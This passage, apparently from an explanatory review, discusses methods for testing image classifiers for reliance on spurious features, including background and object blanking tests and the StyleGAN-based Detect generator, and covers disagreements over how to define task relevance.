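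Two graduate students checked samples of the failures by hand. On ImageNet, 64.1% of the sampled failures with the object blanked out were genuine, as were 96.4% of those with the background blanked out. On COCO, the figures were 78.2% and 86.5% respectively. Most of the false alarms came from faulty annotations. In one photograph, the annotators had marked only one of several sweets, so blanking it left the others visible. If the sample for NASNetLarge is representative, about 540 of its 826 failures were genuine, equivalent to 1.3% of its correct answers.

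"Genuine" here means only that the right part of the image was blanked out. It doesn't show that the original answer relied on the background. A network might misclassify an object surrounded by flat grey simply because nothing in the training data looks like that. When Tian and colleagues repeated the test on one network with 15 fill colours instead of three, the number of failures with the background blanked out rose from 5,394 to 6,612. They conclude that three colours are enough because the two sets of results are strongly correlated, but the 23% rise suggests that some failures are caused by the fill colour.

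Failures with the object blanked out are more convincing, because the network still predicts an object that is no longer there. But this check is lenient. A network passes if its certainty drops even slightly, so the check probably misses some predictions that depend mainly on the background. For each network, the true share of such predictions is probably between the two figures.

The shortcut network with y = 2·n2 shows why the object check is more dependable than the background check. Changing s never affects y, so blanking out the animal never changes the answer or its certainty, and the object check always fails. If the three colours used to blank out the background correspond to b = 0, 0.5 and 1, the network answers "camel", "camel" and "cow". A correctly classified cow then fails the background check on two of the three colours, while a correctly classified camel passes, although the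 network used the background for both.

### Generating images with one feature changed

Filling an area with grey removes everything in it at once. Detect, the test generator that Chen and colleagues presented in January 2026, is meant to change one feature at a time and keep the image realistic. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator controlled by thousands of numbers called channels. Many of these channels each affect a single visible property, such as the lighting or the shape of the eyebrows.

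Detect works through the following steps.

1. It generates an image, such as a face, and runs the network under test on it.
2. It calculates which channels the network's logit is most sensitive to.
3. It changes each of those channels separately, in the direction that lowers the logit, and keeps the ones that have a large effect. In the experiment on spurious features this meant a drop of at least 40%.
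4. It shows the original image, the altered image and a map of the differences to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The model decides whether the relevant property, such as the presence of glasses, has changed.
5. If the property has not changed, the feature is spurious, because the network should have held steady. If it has changed, Detect searches for the smallest alteration that flips the network's answer, and the vision-language model labels the resulting image.

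Chen and colleagues compared two networks that detect glasses, a ResNet50 with 99.70% accuracy and a transformer called SWAG with 99.17%. They scored each network by the share of its influential channels that were relevant to the task.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images with a relevant change | 329 | 55 |
| Altered images with a spurious change | 86 | 113 |
| Relevant channels | 68 | 39 |
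| Spurious channels | 36 | 56 |
| Share of channels that were relevant | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate but depend on rather different features. SWAG's spurious features included face width and lighting strength, while ResNet50's included eyebrow height and clothing. Chen and colleagues had chosen SWAG for its reported robustness to spurious features, so its lower share is surprising. They suggest that SWAG depended more on incidental cues because they did not retrain its main layers for this task.

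The exact shares deserve some caution because the relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the number analysed. They total 104 for ResNet50, where 94 channels were analysed, and 95 for SWAG, where 60 were. Some channels were apparently counted as both, perhaps because the same channel changes the glasses in one face and only the eyebrows in another. For SWAG, this would apply to more than half of the channels. The counts of altered images don't have this problem, and they show an even larger gap between the models, with 79% relevant for ResNet50 and 33% for SWAG.

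Chen and colleagues also tried an older method that uses relevance propagation to map the most relevant pixels and then clusters the maps. The maps repeatedly highlighted the area around the eyes, but didn't show whether the network was responding to the glasses or the eyebrows. Importance-driven coverage also uses relevance propagation and has the same problem, because a tester can know that a neuron matters without knowing what it responds to.

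To repair the ResNet50, Chen and colleagues retrained its last layer on a mixture of 80% original and 20% generated images. Accuracy rose from 0.935 to 1.000 on generated images held back from the retraining and stayed at 0.997 on the ordinary test set. This is encouraging, but the held-back images came from the same generator as the retraining images, and the same vision-language model labelled them. Chen and colleagues don't report the share of relevant channels after the repair, so it isn't clear whether the network came to rely less on eyebrows and clothing.

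### Who decides what is relevant

Detect and the blanking tests both need someone to say which features are relevant, which is easy enough for a feature like glasses. Under the definition Chen and colleagues use, a feature is task-relevant if changing it can change the correct answer, so whoever decides the correct answers also decides which features are relevant.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. It defines a feature as "task-relevant" if it takes exactly as many distinct values as there are classes. A background that is always either desert or pasture would be task-relevant by that definition, but irrelevant by the one Chen and colleagues use.

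Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. Statisticians use the word for any relationship that isn't causal, but very few of the papers in the survey relied on a causal definition. Bell and Wang found four other standards:

- relevance: the feature should have something to do with the task
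- generalisability: the correlation should hold on new data
- human-likeness: a person doing the task would use it
- harmfulness: using it should not cause social or ethical harm

One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals. It had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Such a network arguably fails all four standards, although it might keep predicting well at the same hospitals.

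In other cases the standards conflict. Tian and colleagues found that failures were most common when the object was small, and their examples include balls in sports photographs. Under their definition, the surrounding players are irrelevant because the ball alone determines the label. Yet a person would probably also use the players to work out what kind of ball is in the distance. A tester who wants the network to behave like a person would accept its use of the players, but a tester worried about balls lying in unusual places would not.

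Bell and Wang trace the problem to the developer's intentions. Infinitely many functions fit any training set, and the data don't determine which one the developer wanted. A coverage criterion computed from the network and its training data can't identify it either, which is a strong reason to doubt that any such criterion could measure task relevance on its own. Information about what the developer wanted has to come from outside, through labels, written requirements or examples.

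Those labels are only moderately reliable. The two students who checked the blanked images agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.955, where 1 is complete agreement), but they only had to judge whether an object was visible. The annotations they were checking were considerably worse. Besides the missed objects, one box around a car wheel left out most of the tyre, and a lettuce was labelled as broccoli.

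Chen and colleagues compared several vision-language models with 69 people, who together answered 1,069 questions. The models mostly did well at detecting whether a person in an image wore glasses. They had more difficulty judging whether an alteration had changed a relevant feature, which is the judgement that separates spurious features from valid ones. A vision-language model may also have its own shortcuts. If it associates glasses with the same kind of face as the network under test does, both will make the same mistake and the tester will not notice.

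People and vision-language models can also judge only features they can perceive. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) points out that networks may use features that humans cannot notice. Such features fall outside the definitions in Detect, which cover only properties a person can interpret.

Some tasks also need specialist knowledge. Chen and colleagues say that general-purpose vision-language models can't reliably judge relevance in medical images or between similar breeds of dog. For such tasks they use a simpler version of Detect that skips this judgement and only looks for alterations that flip the answer. For chest X-rays, a radiologist would still have to look at the altered images to decide whether the model was using a shortcut or responding legitimately.
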